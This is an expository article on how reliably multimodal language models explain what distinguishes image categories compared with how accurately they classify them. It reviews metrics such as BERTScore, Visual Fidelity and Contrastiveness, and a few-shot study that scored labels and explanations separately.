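# How reliably language models explain what distinguishes one category from another, compared with how well they classify

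## Naming a category and describing what sets it apart

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a set of categories. It usually outputs the category's name, called the *label*, sometimes with a confidence score. Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text, can also give a reason in words. A user can upload a photograph of a flower, get the label "dandelion", and then ask how to tell the plant from cat's-ear, a common weed with very similar yellow flower heads. Answering that question is a different task from labeling the photograph. A good answer would mention that a dandelion has a single head on a hollow, unbranched stem, whereas the stems of cat's-ear are solid and usually fork. "It has a yellow flower" would be true of the photograph but wouldn't help, because both plants have yellow flowers.

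*Fine-grained classification* means telling apart similar categories within one kind, such as flower species or car models. These categories share most of their visible features, so most true statements about an image don't help distinguish them. A model can also choose the correct label but give an incorrect reason for it. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that named a flower's species correctly but described its visible petals incorrectly.

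An *explanation* here is text that gives the reason one particular image received its label. A *class description* is text about what members of a category generally look like. In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) make the same distinction for medical images, separating the question of why a particular lesion counts as malignant from the question of how malignant lesions differ from benign ones.

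### How the models produce a label

Most multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder turns small patches of the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives image and text as one sequence. It generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each based on the image, the prompt and the tokens already written (*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025). Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has this structure, and its connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into one vector (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

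Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, report that most multimodal models still start from a separately pretrained vision encoder, while Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch alongside the language model and some other models have no encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026) lists Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling among the models without one. Brown and colleagues trained models of each design on the same data, with language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, even when the language model was enlarged by as many parameters as the encoder had.

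The last step, which all these designs share, is the one that matters for explanations. In that step, the model generates both the label and the explanation one token at a time. If the label comes first, every later word depends partly on it, so "jagged leaves" is likely to follow "dandelion" whether or not the photograph shows any leaves.

A *matching model* scores how well an image fits a given text but writes no text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the best-known one, CLIP, on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in a shared space. For each batch of N pairs, training compares all N×N combinations of image and text and adjusts the encoders to make the N real pairs more similar and the mismatched ones less similar.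 Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

CLIP classifies a photograph of a flower by encoding the photograph and a sentence such as "A photo of a dandelion." for each candidate category, then computing the cosine similarity between the photograph and each sentence. A softmax function turns the scaled scores into probabilities, and the category with the highest probability becomes the label. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. It outputs only a score for each category, so it gives no explanation for its choice that a reader could check.

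Newer matching models are trained differently but work on the same principle. SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) is trained to decide separately whether each combination of image and text matches, along with some additional objectives. The two kinds of model also overlap, because Qwen3-VL's vision encoder starts from the published weights of SigLIP 2.

### Four properties of an explanation

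People may call an explanation good for several reasons. It is *true to the image* if the image supports every claim in it. It is *true of the category* if its claims hold for typical members. It is *distinguishing* if the features it names are much more common in this category than in the categories it could be confused with. It is *faithful* if it reports what actually led the model to choose its label.

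A model can name a category correctly without correctly describing what sets it apart, or the reverse. Suppose a photograph shows a dandelion head from above, with a bee on it and no stem in view.

- "There is a bee on the flower" is true to the image. It is no general truth about dandelions, bees visit cat's-ear too, and the label need not have depended on the bee.
- "The plant forms round heads of white seeds" is true of dandelions. Nothing of the sort is in this picture, and cat's-ear forms them as well.
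- For the distinguishing property, imagine that a white streak on the petals occurs in 5% of dandelions and 0.05% of cat's-ears (both figures are invented). A white streak would then be strong evidence for a dandelion, although most dandelions lack one and so does this flower.
- Now imagine a model that mistakes shadows on the petals for dark spots, treats dark spots as a sign of dandelions, and writes "because of the dark spots". The report is faithful and botanically worthless.

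The reverse of that last case is probably the one to worry about in practice. A model might write "one head on a hollow, unbranched stem", and the stem might be clearly visible, when the model based its label on the mown lawn in the background. Comparing the text with the photograph or a field guide would not reveal this, because the description is accurate.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it, for language systems in general. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A plausible explanation need not be true, since people can find a false one convincing. Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), is closer to the distinction needed here because it treats how accurately an explanation describes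 the model's decision process as independent of whether it gives correct grounds for the answer.

### How much a feature distinguishes

The distinguishing property has a standard measure. For a feature f and two categories a and b, it is the likelihood ratio

P(f | a) / P(f | b),

the share of a's members that show f, divided by the share of b's members that do. "Has green leaves" is true of practically every dandelion and practically every cat's-ear, so its ratio is 1 and the leaves leave the question where it was.

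By Bayes' rule, the odds of a against b after observing f equal the prior odds times this ratio. For example, if two species are equally common and notched petals occur in 80% of a and 20% of b, the ratio is 4, so observing notched petals moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, an 80% probability of a. If b were ten times as common as a where the photograph was taken, the same petals would only bring the odds to 4:10, and b would still be the better guess.

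The ratio always depends on the alternative. Notched petals do not help distinguish the species from a third species in which 80% of flowers also have them. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues raise this difficulty for pet breeds, where a subtle coat marking may identify a breed only by comparison with the other breeds being considered. The question "what distinguishes a?" therefore has no complete answer unless the alternative is specified. A feature can also have a high ratio even if most members of the category lack it. The imaginary white streak has a ratio of 100, but 95 in 100 dandelions do not have it.

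A classifier can use more than one feature, however, which limits what even a very good explanation can do. In another invented example, 21 visible cues bear on whether a flower is species a or b. Each cue alone points to the right species 65% of the time, and for flowers of a given species, an error in one cue doesn't change the chance of an error in another. A classifier that takes a majority vote is right whenever at least 11 cues are right, which happens about 92% of the time.

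Now let an explanation name three of these cues, accurately and honestly. Someone who votes with just those three is right with probability

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72.

Naming seven cues would raise this to 80%, and naming eleven would raise it to 85%. When the description names only three, every claim in it is correct and the classifier did use all three cues, but the description leaves out about half of the classifier's advantage over a coin toss.

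The result in this example depends heavily on the cues being independent. Real cues overlap, since a plant with large flowers will tend to have long petals. If all 21 cues were always right or wrong together, the full vote would be right 65% of the time, the same as any single cue, and a short explanation would lose nothing. Real categories presumably fall between full independence and complete overlap. The 72% also assumes that somebody chose the three cues before looking at the flower. Choosing them afterwards from the winning side of the vote will always yield three that agree, whether the label is right or wrong, because that side has at least 11 cues.

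Agarwal and colleagues tested whether words describing a classifier could help people sort the same kinds of images. They fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image vectors to separate melanoma from benign skin lesions, then approximated it as a weighted sum of CLIP's vectors for 14 everyday terms such as "coarse", "round" and "low contrast". Twelve people without medical training sorted 50 lesion images, first unaided and then with the three top-weighted terms for each class. Their average accuracy rose from 52.2%, about chance, to 62.0%. The classifier scored 76.5% on its full test set, and the researchers chose the 50 images so that its accuracy on them would be about the same. On a second task, with breast masses, the classifier scored 64.4%, while eleven participants performed at chance both with and without the terms.

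The direction fits the invented example, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The words approximated the classifier poorly, with a cosine similarity between its actual weights and the word-based version of only 0.10 for melanoma and 0.11 for breast masses (1 is a perfect match). Lay readers may also not know what "coarse" looks like on skin. And since everyone did the unaided round first, some of the gain could be due to practice, although accuracy changed little within either round (from 52.7% to 51.7% in the first, and from 60.7% to 63.3% in the second).

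### An early attempt to train for both

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea that a machine's explanation should be both relevant to the image and specific to the class. Image-captioning systems of the time produced text that could fit more than one class. A caption like "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" can be accurate for a photograph of a western grebe but could also describe a Laysan albatross. Text based only on the category may not match the image. A stock definition of the downy woodpecker mentions a red spot on the head, which many of these birds have but one bird in the paper's example photographs did not. For the grebe, the researchers wanted a sentence that mentions the red eye, which is visible in the picture and distinguishes the grebe from the albatross.

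Their system used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, each with five descriptive sentences written by people. An image classifier with 84% accuracy supplied visual features. A recurrent network, the usual text generator before today's language models, used those features and the predicted label to write a sentence. Its training combined two objectives.

The relevance objective rewarded the network for assigning a high probability to each next word of a human-written sentence, given the image, the label and the words so far. This taught the network to describe what was in the image, but a generic phrase such as "a white bird with grey wings" could also score well. For the discriminative objective, the network produced a whole sentence, and a second classifier estimated the probability of the correct species from that sentence alone. This probability was the reward, so the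 sentence had to contain enough information to identify the bird. If all species are equally common, this reward is in effect the likelihood ratio extended to many categories, and it is high when the sentence is much more probable for this species than for the other 199.

Choosing a word is a discrete step, so gradients cannot pass through it in ordinary training. Hendricks and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that samples a sentence and raises its probability in proportion to the reward it receives.

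The sentence classifier used in training identified the correct species from only 22% of human-written sentences it had not trained on, compared with 84% for the classifier that had the photographs. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that many of the sentences contain nothing distinctive. Training against the sentence classifier still had an effect. It recognised the species from 59% of the full system's sentences, compared with 22% for a version that worked from the image alone. The researchers considered this comparison unfair because some versions had been trained to produce sentences that this classifier would recognise. As a fairer check, they ranked all 200 species by how closely each one's human-written sentences resembled the generated one. The correct species ranked 13th on average for the full system and 24th for the image-only version.

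Two experienced bird watchers then ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 images, with 1 as the best rank. The full system averaged 2.78, the version that had only the label 2.92, and the version that had only the image 3.11. Random ordering would average 3, so the experts' preference was slight, and two judges may be too few to show that it was real.

The two objectives can also conflict. When the researchers gave the network a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it generated a sentence that mentioned colours not in the photograph.

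Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which explains how the network arrived at its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which shows how the visible evidence fits the label ("because it has red eyes"). They designed their system to produce justifications, which they considered more useful to non-experts. Neither training objective measures whether an explanation is faithful to the features the image classifier used, so the system could earn full reward for mentioning a grebe's red eye even if the classifier had relied on the water around the bird.

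## How the quality of an explanation is measured

Classification accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's label matches the reference label. There is no single correct explanation to compare a model's explanation with. One person may identify a dandelion by its stem and another by its leaves, and both explanations can be right. An explanation can also mix true and false claims. Each existing measure captures only some of the four properties, and a high score on it is weak evidence about the others.

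### Accuracy also depends on the test

Even label accuracy depends on which reference labels are used. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested five multimodal models on ImageNet after relabeling 31,250 of its validation images. About 38% of these images showed objects from several categories, and another 4% showed nothing from any category on the list. For almost 10% of the images, the original label was not among the new ones. GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) scored 76.4% against the original labels and 82.4% against the new ones. EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at 90%.

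Some of GPT-4o's gain comes from more lenient scoring, since an answer counts as correct if it matches any of an image's new labels or if no label fits the image. But EVA-02 was scored the same way and gained nothing. It had probably learned some of ImageNet's labeling habits, including the errors. The labeling problem is worse for fine-grained categories. On 159 images of four kinds of weasel and ferret, an expert's labels agreed with the original ones only 70% of the time, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64% to 84% when it was scored against the expert's labels.

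Multimodal models also write answers that aren't on the list of categories. When Kisel and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model from 2024, all 1,000 category names and told it to choose one, it wrote something else for 27% of the images. With those answers counted as errors, it scored 43.4% against the original labels. The researchers then used a text encoder to replace each of those answers with the category name closest in meaning, which raised the score to 52.7%. When they left the list out of the prompt and converted every answer this way, the model scored 62.0% on the same images.

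Multiple-choice tests raise accuracy. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the three wrong options were random categories, 90.7% when they were categories that EVA-02 tended to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000 categories. Its accuracy also rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when each request contained ten images of the same category instead of a random mix, because models often gave every image in such a batch the same label.

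If a model only has to choose among four unrelated categories, the labeling test is easy, and this accounts for part of the gap between a high labeling score and a low explanation score. All of these problems with labeling tests have workable fixes, because a label is one item from a finite list.

### Similarity to a human explanation

The cheapest way to score free text is to compare it with a text that a person wrote for the same image. Older measures counted shared words and phrases, so they gave low scores to good paraphrases. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced for translations and image captions, compares meanings instead. A language model converts every token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text, with cosine similarity as the measure. For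 a reference with m token vectors r and a candidate with n token vectors c,

recall R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

precision P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Recall is low if the candidate leaves out something in the reference, and precision is low if it adds something. With this method, "consumers prefer imported cars" can score well against "people like foreign cars" even though they share only the word "cars".

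These formulas do not use the image. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) illustrates the consequence. In this task, a model decides whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a 2024 model from Meta, reached 83.3% accuracy after fine-tuning. Its explanations had a BERTScore F1 of 89.16% when compared with human ones, which Pitta and colleagues interpret as high semantic similarity.

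Without fine-tuning, the model's explanations scored 86.6% and 86.9% on two versions of the prompt when it received the real photographs, and 87.1% on both when it received completely black images instead. Label accuracy fell with the black images, from 44.5% to 36.0% on one version and from 41.3% to 36.9% on the other, which is about chance for three options. Given a black image and the sentence "the man is inside washing dishes", the model described a person at a sink, actively washing dishes.

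Overlap in subject matter probably explains much of this. Human and invented explanations about a man washing dishes will both mention the man and the dishes, since the model can take these from the sentence in the prompt. A wrong detail also lowers the score only slightly. Suppose the reference is "hollow unbranched stem" and the explanation is "hollow branched stem", with hypothetical similarities of 0.97, 0.85 and 0.97 for the three pairs of words. The F1 is 0.93, although the explanation gets the decisive feature backwards.

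The scale makes 89% look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues observed that raw scores fall in a narrow range, and recommend rescaling them as (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. The developers acknowledge in their release notes on PyUp that one common family of encoders gives good and bad examples very similar raw scores, although it ranks them correctly. In the usage example from PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759 after rescaling, which implies a b of about 0.83 for the software's standard English encoder. If Pitta and colleagues' scores came from that encoder, the fine-tuned model's 89.16% would become 0.36. The untuned model's scores would become 0.21 and 0.22 with real photographs, and 0.24 with black images.

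On that scale, fine-tuning made a clear difference. Pitta and colleagues report no explanation scores for the fine-tuned model on black images, so it is unknown how much of its gain came from the photographs. It may have learned to write in the style of the human explanations. For the untuned model, which was scored on both photographs and black images, the photographs made no visible difference.

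BERTScore works better for translations than for explanations because a translation is supposed to mean the same as its reference, and an explanation doesn't have to. If the reference mentions the stem and the model correctly describes the leaves, the score drops even though the model made no mistake.

### Checking the claims and the alternatives

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations without a reference text. Its two scores are meant to help users who can't see the image, such as blind people asking about a photograph, judge when to trust an answer. The scores correspond roughly to two of the four properties.

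*Visual Fidelity* measures whether an explanation accurately describes the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes/no questions, each worded so that "yes" confirms one visible detail. It then answers each question from the image. The score is the fraction of answers that are "yes".

*Contrastiveness* measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the other options. GPT-4o masks every mention of a candidate answer in the explanation, so that "it is noon, therefore noon" earns nothing, and rewrites the question with each candidate as a statement. A separate model then estimates the probability that the masked explanation implies each statement. For the chosen answer a₀,

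Contrastiveness = P(explanation implies a₀) / Σⱼ P(explanation implies aⱼ),

where the sum includes a₀ and all the alternatives.

He and colleagues give the example of a model asked what time of day a photograph shows. The options are morning, noon, afternoon and dawn, and the right answer is afternoon. The model answered "noon" and explained that there was a clock on the building and that the shadows suggested the sun was at its peak. The claim about the sun was wrong, and Visual Fidelity was 0.50. The explanation also left out the time on the clock. The implied probabilities were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, 0.01 for morning and almost zero for dawn, so Contrastiveness was 0.98 / 1.71 ≈ 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29. Three older text-only measures scored the same explanation between 0.88 and 1.00.

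Contrastiveness is only loosely related to the likelihood ratio of a visible feature. In another of the paper's examples, a model correctly identified the white substance on some cupcakes as icing, and explained mostly that icing is a usual topping and a common ingredient in cupcake recipes. This explanation scored 0.996, although it would not help anyone tell icing from butter or mayonnaise by looking. A third explanation justified the correct answer "pink" by saying that the man was wearing pink pajamas. It scored 0.07, presumably because masking the word "pink" removed the only evidence.

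The score is also relative. If an explanation implies the chosen answer with a probability of 0.02 and each of three alternatives with a probability of 0.001, Contrastiveness is 0.87, even though the explanation barely supports the chosen answer. Because the calculation doesn't use the image, an invented detail can raise the score as much as a real one, which is a good reason to multiply the two scores.

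He and colleagues tested how well the scores track correct answers, using three models (LLaVA-v1.5-7B from 2023, Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 2025 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o) and 500 questions from each of three test sets. They subtracted the average score of explanations for wrong answers from the average for right ones, so a useless score would have a difference of zero. On A-OKVQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, the average difference was 0.12 for Visual Fidelity, 0.26 for Contrastiveness and 0.30 for their product. The best of the older measures reached 0.15. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects, the product's difference was only 0.13.

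The third set, VizWiz, consists of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs. The product's average difference was 0.06, and for GPT-4o it was −0.08, meaning that explanations of "wrong" answers scored higher. He and colleagues attribute this largely to the reference answers. For example, GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" where the reference was "tall buildings". An expert examined 20 of its supposedly wrong answers with high Visual Fidelity and judged 12 of them valid, so noisy labels distort this test of explanations too. Label noise doesn't account for everything, since Qwen2.5-VL's difference was also small even though only 5 of its 20 answers were judged valid. For LLaVA, 3 of 20 were.

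A simpler signal, the probability that a model assigns to the first token of its own answer, sometimes does about as well. For LLaVA on A-OKVQA, this probability had a difference of 0.25, compared with 0.32 for the product, and matched the actual rate of correct answers more closely. That advantage disappeared on MMMU-Pro.

### Do the scores help people?

He et al. also tested the scores on people. Participants saw a question, LLaVA's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to tell. LLaVA had answered 50 of the 100 A-OKVQA questions wrongly. Each condition had 30 different participants, who each judged answers to ten questions.

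| What participants saw with the explanation | Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual Fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

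The product raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. The random number also led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but they rejected more right ones, so their accuracy barely changed. Even with the best score, participants believed almost half of the wrong answers. On VizWiz, where the researchers tested only Visual Fidelity, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.7%, and to 69.1% when participants saw a list of confirmed and unconfirmed details instead of a number.

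In a follow-up study, participants judged each answer first without an explanation, then with one, and finally with a score as well. Across seven groups on A-OKVQA, 63% to 86% of judgments were "unsure" before the explanation and 17% to 38% after it. Accuracy among the other judgments rose in four groups and fell in three. The two stages aren't strictly comparable, because people who decided without an explanation probably did so on easier questions. But the explanations clearly made people more willing to decide, and there is no sign that they made them reliably more accurate.

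### Grading by a model or an expert

Instead of applying a formula, researchers can use a *judge model*, a second language model that reads explanations and grades them against a written scale. It can assess a correct explanation that no reference text anticipated, but what it can verify depends on its input and its prior knowledge. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues gave their judge the photograph and the candidate labels but not the example images from the classifier's prompt, so it had to rely on its own knowledge of what separates the categories. Its grades for distinguishing features correlated at 0.66 with the average of three human raters.

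That may be enough for common flowers. With two similar beetles, the judge may be unable to see the marking that distinguishes them, or may have learned the same mistake as the model it is grading. Agreement with human raters is weak evidence against these errors unless the raters are familiar with beetles.

The same concern applies to the automatic checks in Visual Fidelity. Three experts reviewed 210 of its questions and found that 95% were properly based on the explanation and the image, and that GPT-4o answered 95% correctly. Those questions concerned everyday photographs, in which most details are easy to see. Two experts also graded 100 explanations. Their agreement with each other was 0.68 on whether the details matched the image and 0.46 on whether the explanation ruled out the alternatives, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The automatic scores' agreement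 with the experts was about 0.50 on the first criterion and 0.42 on the second. One of the two experts co-wrote the paper.

Subject experts can check the most about an explanation. A physician grading a model's account of a scan can judge whether the finding is there, whether it is typical of the disease and whether it rules out other diagnoses. But experts are slow and expensive, and judging by the kappa of 0.46, they may disagree about what counts as ruling something out. Careful people also make mistakes on simpler tasks. Kisel and colleagues had trained annotators re-examine 1,894 images to which they had given a single new label that differed from the original. The annotators found their new label completely wrong in about half. These images were unusually difficult, and for the second review the annotators also had suggestions from GPT-4o and other sources.

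No grader of this kind can be used to determine whether an explanation is faithful. A model that described the stem would get the same score whether it had relied on the stem or the lawn, because none of the measures described so far uses information about how the model chose its label. He and colleagues obtained their A-OKVQA and VizWiz explanations by giving the model its own answer in a second prompt and asking for the reasoning. They argue that this makes the explanation reflect the model's own reasoning, but the same prompt would also produce a justification for an answer that came from another source.

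An explanation is faithful if it gives the model's actual reasons for choosing a label. Testing this requires an experiment on the model. If the explanation cites a fruit's stem, for example, researchers can remove the stem from the photograph and see whether the label changes. Another test has a classifier or a person sort new images using only the description. This directly tests whether the described features distinguish the categories, but it doesn't show why the original model chose its label.

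| Measure | True to the image | True of the category | Distinguishing | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Only indirectly, through the reference text | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | No |
| Visual Fidelity | Yes, for details the checking model can see | No | No | No |
| Contrastiveness | No | No | Partly, against the listed alternatives | No |
| Judge model | Partly | Partly, from its own knowledge | Partly, from its own knowledge | No |
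| Subject experts | Yes, for visible details | Yes | Yes, with some disagreement | No |
| Sorting images by the description | No | Partly | Yes, for the categories tested | No |

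## An experiment that scored labels and explanations separately

In a May 2026 study, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues asked multimodal models to classify images and explain their labels, and scored the labels and explanations separately. The task was *few-shot classification*, in which the prompt includes a handful of labelled example images and the model gets no further training. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a proprietary Google model from 2025, and three models with public weights: Gemma 4 26B (Google, 2026), Qwen3 VL 8B (Alibaba, 2025) and LLaMA 4 Scout (Meta, 2025).

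The images came from four standard datasets. Flowers has 102 species, Pets has 37 breeds of cat and dog, CIFAR-10 has low-resolution pictures from ten general categories, and DTD has 47 textures. In each trial, the prompt contained one or five example images from each of two, three or four categories, followed by a new image to classify. There were 12 new images for each combination of category count and examples per category, or 72 per dataset. Each model classified all 288 images under five conditions. The models had to give only a label in one condition and a label with an explanation in the other four, for a total of 4,608 explained trials across all models. Random guessing would be right about 36% of the time.

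All models saw the same examples and images in every condition, so the choice of examples and images can't explain differences between conditions. The categories in each trial appear to have been chosen at random, so most flower trials probably involved species that look nothing alike, and a description as simple as "yellow" may often have been enough to tell them apart.

### What the models had to write

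A shared set of instructions told the model to work out from the examples which visible features distinguish the categories, compare the new image with them, and choose one label from a list. It also told the model not to use outside knowledge. The conditions differed in what the model had to write before the label:

- nothing;
- a short explanation in free text;
- a list of features, as short as possible, in noun phrases;
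- IF-THEN rules;
- axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining categories.

The prompt for the rules asked for the following steps, here in paraphrase:

1. List the critical features visible in the new image, each with its value.
2. Write IF-THEN rules for all the candidate categories, based on visible patterns in the examples and the new image. Use one rule per category if possible.
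3. State which rule the new image fits best and briefly explain why, without mentioning any feature that isn't on the list.
4. Give the label, copied exactly from the list of options.

For the dandelion, a good answer might list "stem: unbranched" and then give two rules, "IF the stem is unbranched THEN dandelion" and "IF the stem forks THEN cat's-ear". It would then say that the first rule fits the photograph and end with "dandelion". The rules briefly describe the classes, and the other parts explain one label.

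The axioms have a similar structure in stricter notation. A definition could look like this:

Dandelion ≡ hasVisualFeature(UnbranchedStem) ⊓ hasVisualFeature(SingleHead)

It means that something is a dandelion exactly when it has both features. The model then had to record which features the new image shows and which axioms apply to it. In principle, software can check whether the label follows from such statements, which isn't possible with free text. But standard description logic can't express "usually", so the prompt told models to read the symbol for "every member has this feature" as "members tend to have it". A formal checker would still apply the strict meaning, even though many useful features have exceptions.

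Besides being more formal, rules and axioms require more text, a stricter format and a description of every candidate category, so any of these differences could cause a drop in accuracy.

### What the explanations cost in accuracy

The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The last two columns are averages, the first over all four models and the second excluding Qwen3 VL 8B.

| Written before the label | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout | All four | Without Qwen |
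|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Free text | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| Feature list | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| IF-THEN rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| Axioms | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 92.5 |

Averaged across the four models, accuracy fell at every step as the explanation became more formal, from 93.8% to 90.1%. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues emphasize this decline and conclude that deciding and explaining together is fundamentally harder than deciding alone. But no individual model's accuracy fell at every step. Gemini, for example, did best with free text, and LLaMA did slightly better with axioms than with the label alone.

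Most of the overall drop comes from Qwen's labels with axioms. The four models together gave 42 fewer correct labels with axioms than with no explanation, and 35 of those were Qwen's. The other three models fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, or seven labels out of 864. Their average was highest with free text and slightly higher with axioms than with rules.

Asking for free-text reasons lowered the four-model average by about 0.2 points, or two correct labels out of 1,152. Qwen got seven fewer labels right and Gemma one fewer, while Gemini got one more and LLaMA five more. The standard errors for individual models are between 1.0 and 2.2 points, so these changes could easily be noise. People who want an explanation probably ask most often for a sentence or two of reasons, and the study found practically no loss of accuracy from that kind of request.

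Qwen's drop in accuracy with axioms is too large to be noise. It occurred mainly in trials with only one example per category, where accuracy fell from 93.8% to 75.7%. With five examples per category, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 90.3%.

The differences between datasets are too small to conclude much about which kind of image is most affected. In the paper's table, accuracy fell least on textures, by 3.2 points between the label-only condition and axioms, compared with 3.5 for Flowers, 3.8 for CIFAR-10 and 4.1 for Pets. The researchers nevertheless write that it fell most steeply on textures, which they attribute to texture being hard to formalize. LLaMA was more accurate on textures with axioms than without any explanation. The paper reports this gain as a rise from 76.4% to 86.1%, although the figures in its breakdown for that model average 83.3%.

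### Grades for the explanations

A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine measures. It received the new image, the candidate labels, the model's full output and a description of the required format. It was told to grade how well the explanation supported the chosen label, whether or not that label was correct. The measures include whether everything the explanation claims is visible in the image, whether its counts are right, how specific it is and whether its reasoning is coherent, but not whether the explanation is faithful.

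The measure closest to the distinguishing property is called *local discriminativeness*. "Local" means that the judge only considers the categories in that trial. The scale is as follows:

| Score | Share of the named features that are pathognomonic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1–33% |
| 3 | 34–66% |
| 4 | 67–99% |
| 5 | 100% |

*Pathognomonic* is a medical term for a sign that occurs in only one disease. Taken literally, it requires that no member of the other categories show the feature, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. The notched petals from the earlier example, with a ratio of 4, would earn no credit. The judge may have been less strict in practice, but the scale cannot give more credit for strong evidence than for weak.

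The score also depends on how many other features the explanation includes. An explanation that includes only a dandelion's unbranched stem would get a 5. Adding the yellow flower and green leaves would lower the score to a 2 or a 3, because only one of the three features would be distinguishing. (One third is 33.3%, which falls between the bands for those two scores.) A reader could identify the plant equally well from either version. A middling score can therefore mean that the explanation lacks the decisive feature or that it includes that feature along with others that don't distinguish the plant.

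The average scores for each format were:

| Format | Free of hallucination | Specific | Coherent | Distinguishing | Distinguishing, without Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 4.46 | 3.73 | 4.84 | 3.69 | 3.67 |
| Feature list | 4.81 | 3.81 | 4.89 | 3.62 | 3.69 |
| IF-THEN rules | 4.77 | 4.14 | 4.72 | 3.91 | 3.90 |
| Axioms | 4.40 | 2.85 | 2.97 | 3.10 | 3.56 |

Free text scored 4.46 for freedom from hallucination and 3.69 for distinguishing features. This fits the pattern of "it has a yellow flower", which is true of the image but also of other candidates. However, the two scores are on different scales. A 4 for hallucination means the explanation contains one claim the image doesn't support, while a 4 for distinguishing features means at least two thirds of the features set the category apart. These aren't necessarily equally good, so the 0.77-point gap has no clear meaning by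 itself.

Comparing formats on the same measure is safer. Rules had the highest distinguishing score, at 3.91. A likely reason is that the prompt required a rule for every candidate category, which forces the model to contrast them. Rules scored only modestly higher than free text, and the models gave 15 fewer correct labels with rules.

Axioms scored lowest, again mainly because of Qwen. Its distinguishing score fell from 3.75 with free text to 1.69 with axioms, whereas Gemma's rose from 3.69 to 3.99. Qwen's axioms also scored 1.09 for specificity and 1.06 for covering the relevant content of the image, but a perfect 5.00 for conciseness and 4.16 for freedom from hallucination. Explanations with almost no content would probably score this way. They make few or no false claims, so the hallucination score needs to be read together with the others. Qwen may often have copied placeholders from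 the prompt's template, such as "F1", instead of naming features, although the scores alone can't establish that.

The other models had trouble with axioms too. All four models scored between 2.72 and 3.20 for logical coherence on axioms, compared with at least 4.74 on free text. The main advantage of axioms is that software can check them, but the researchers left that check for future work and relied on the judge, so it is unclear how many of the axioms were valid.

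### Correct labels and distinguishing features

The explanations were not much better on datasets where labeling was easier. With the label alone, the models were right on 100% of the flowers and 85.8% of the textures, but the distinguishing scores, averaged over all four explanation formats, were 3.64 for flowers and 3.53 for textures. Pets (3.55) and CIFAR-10 (3.60) were in between.

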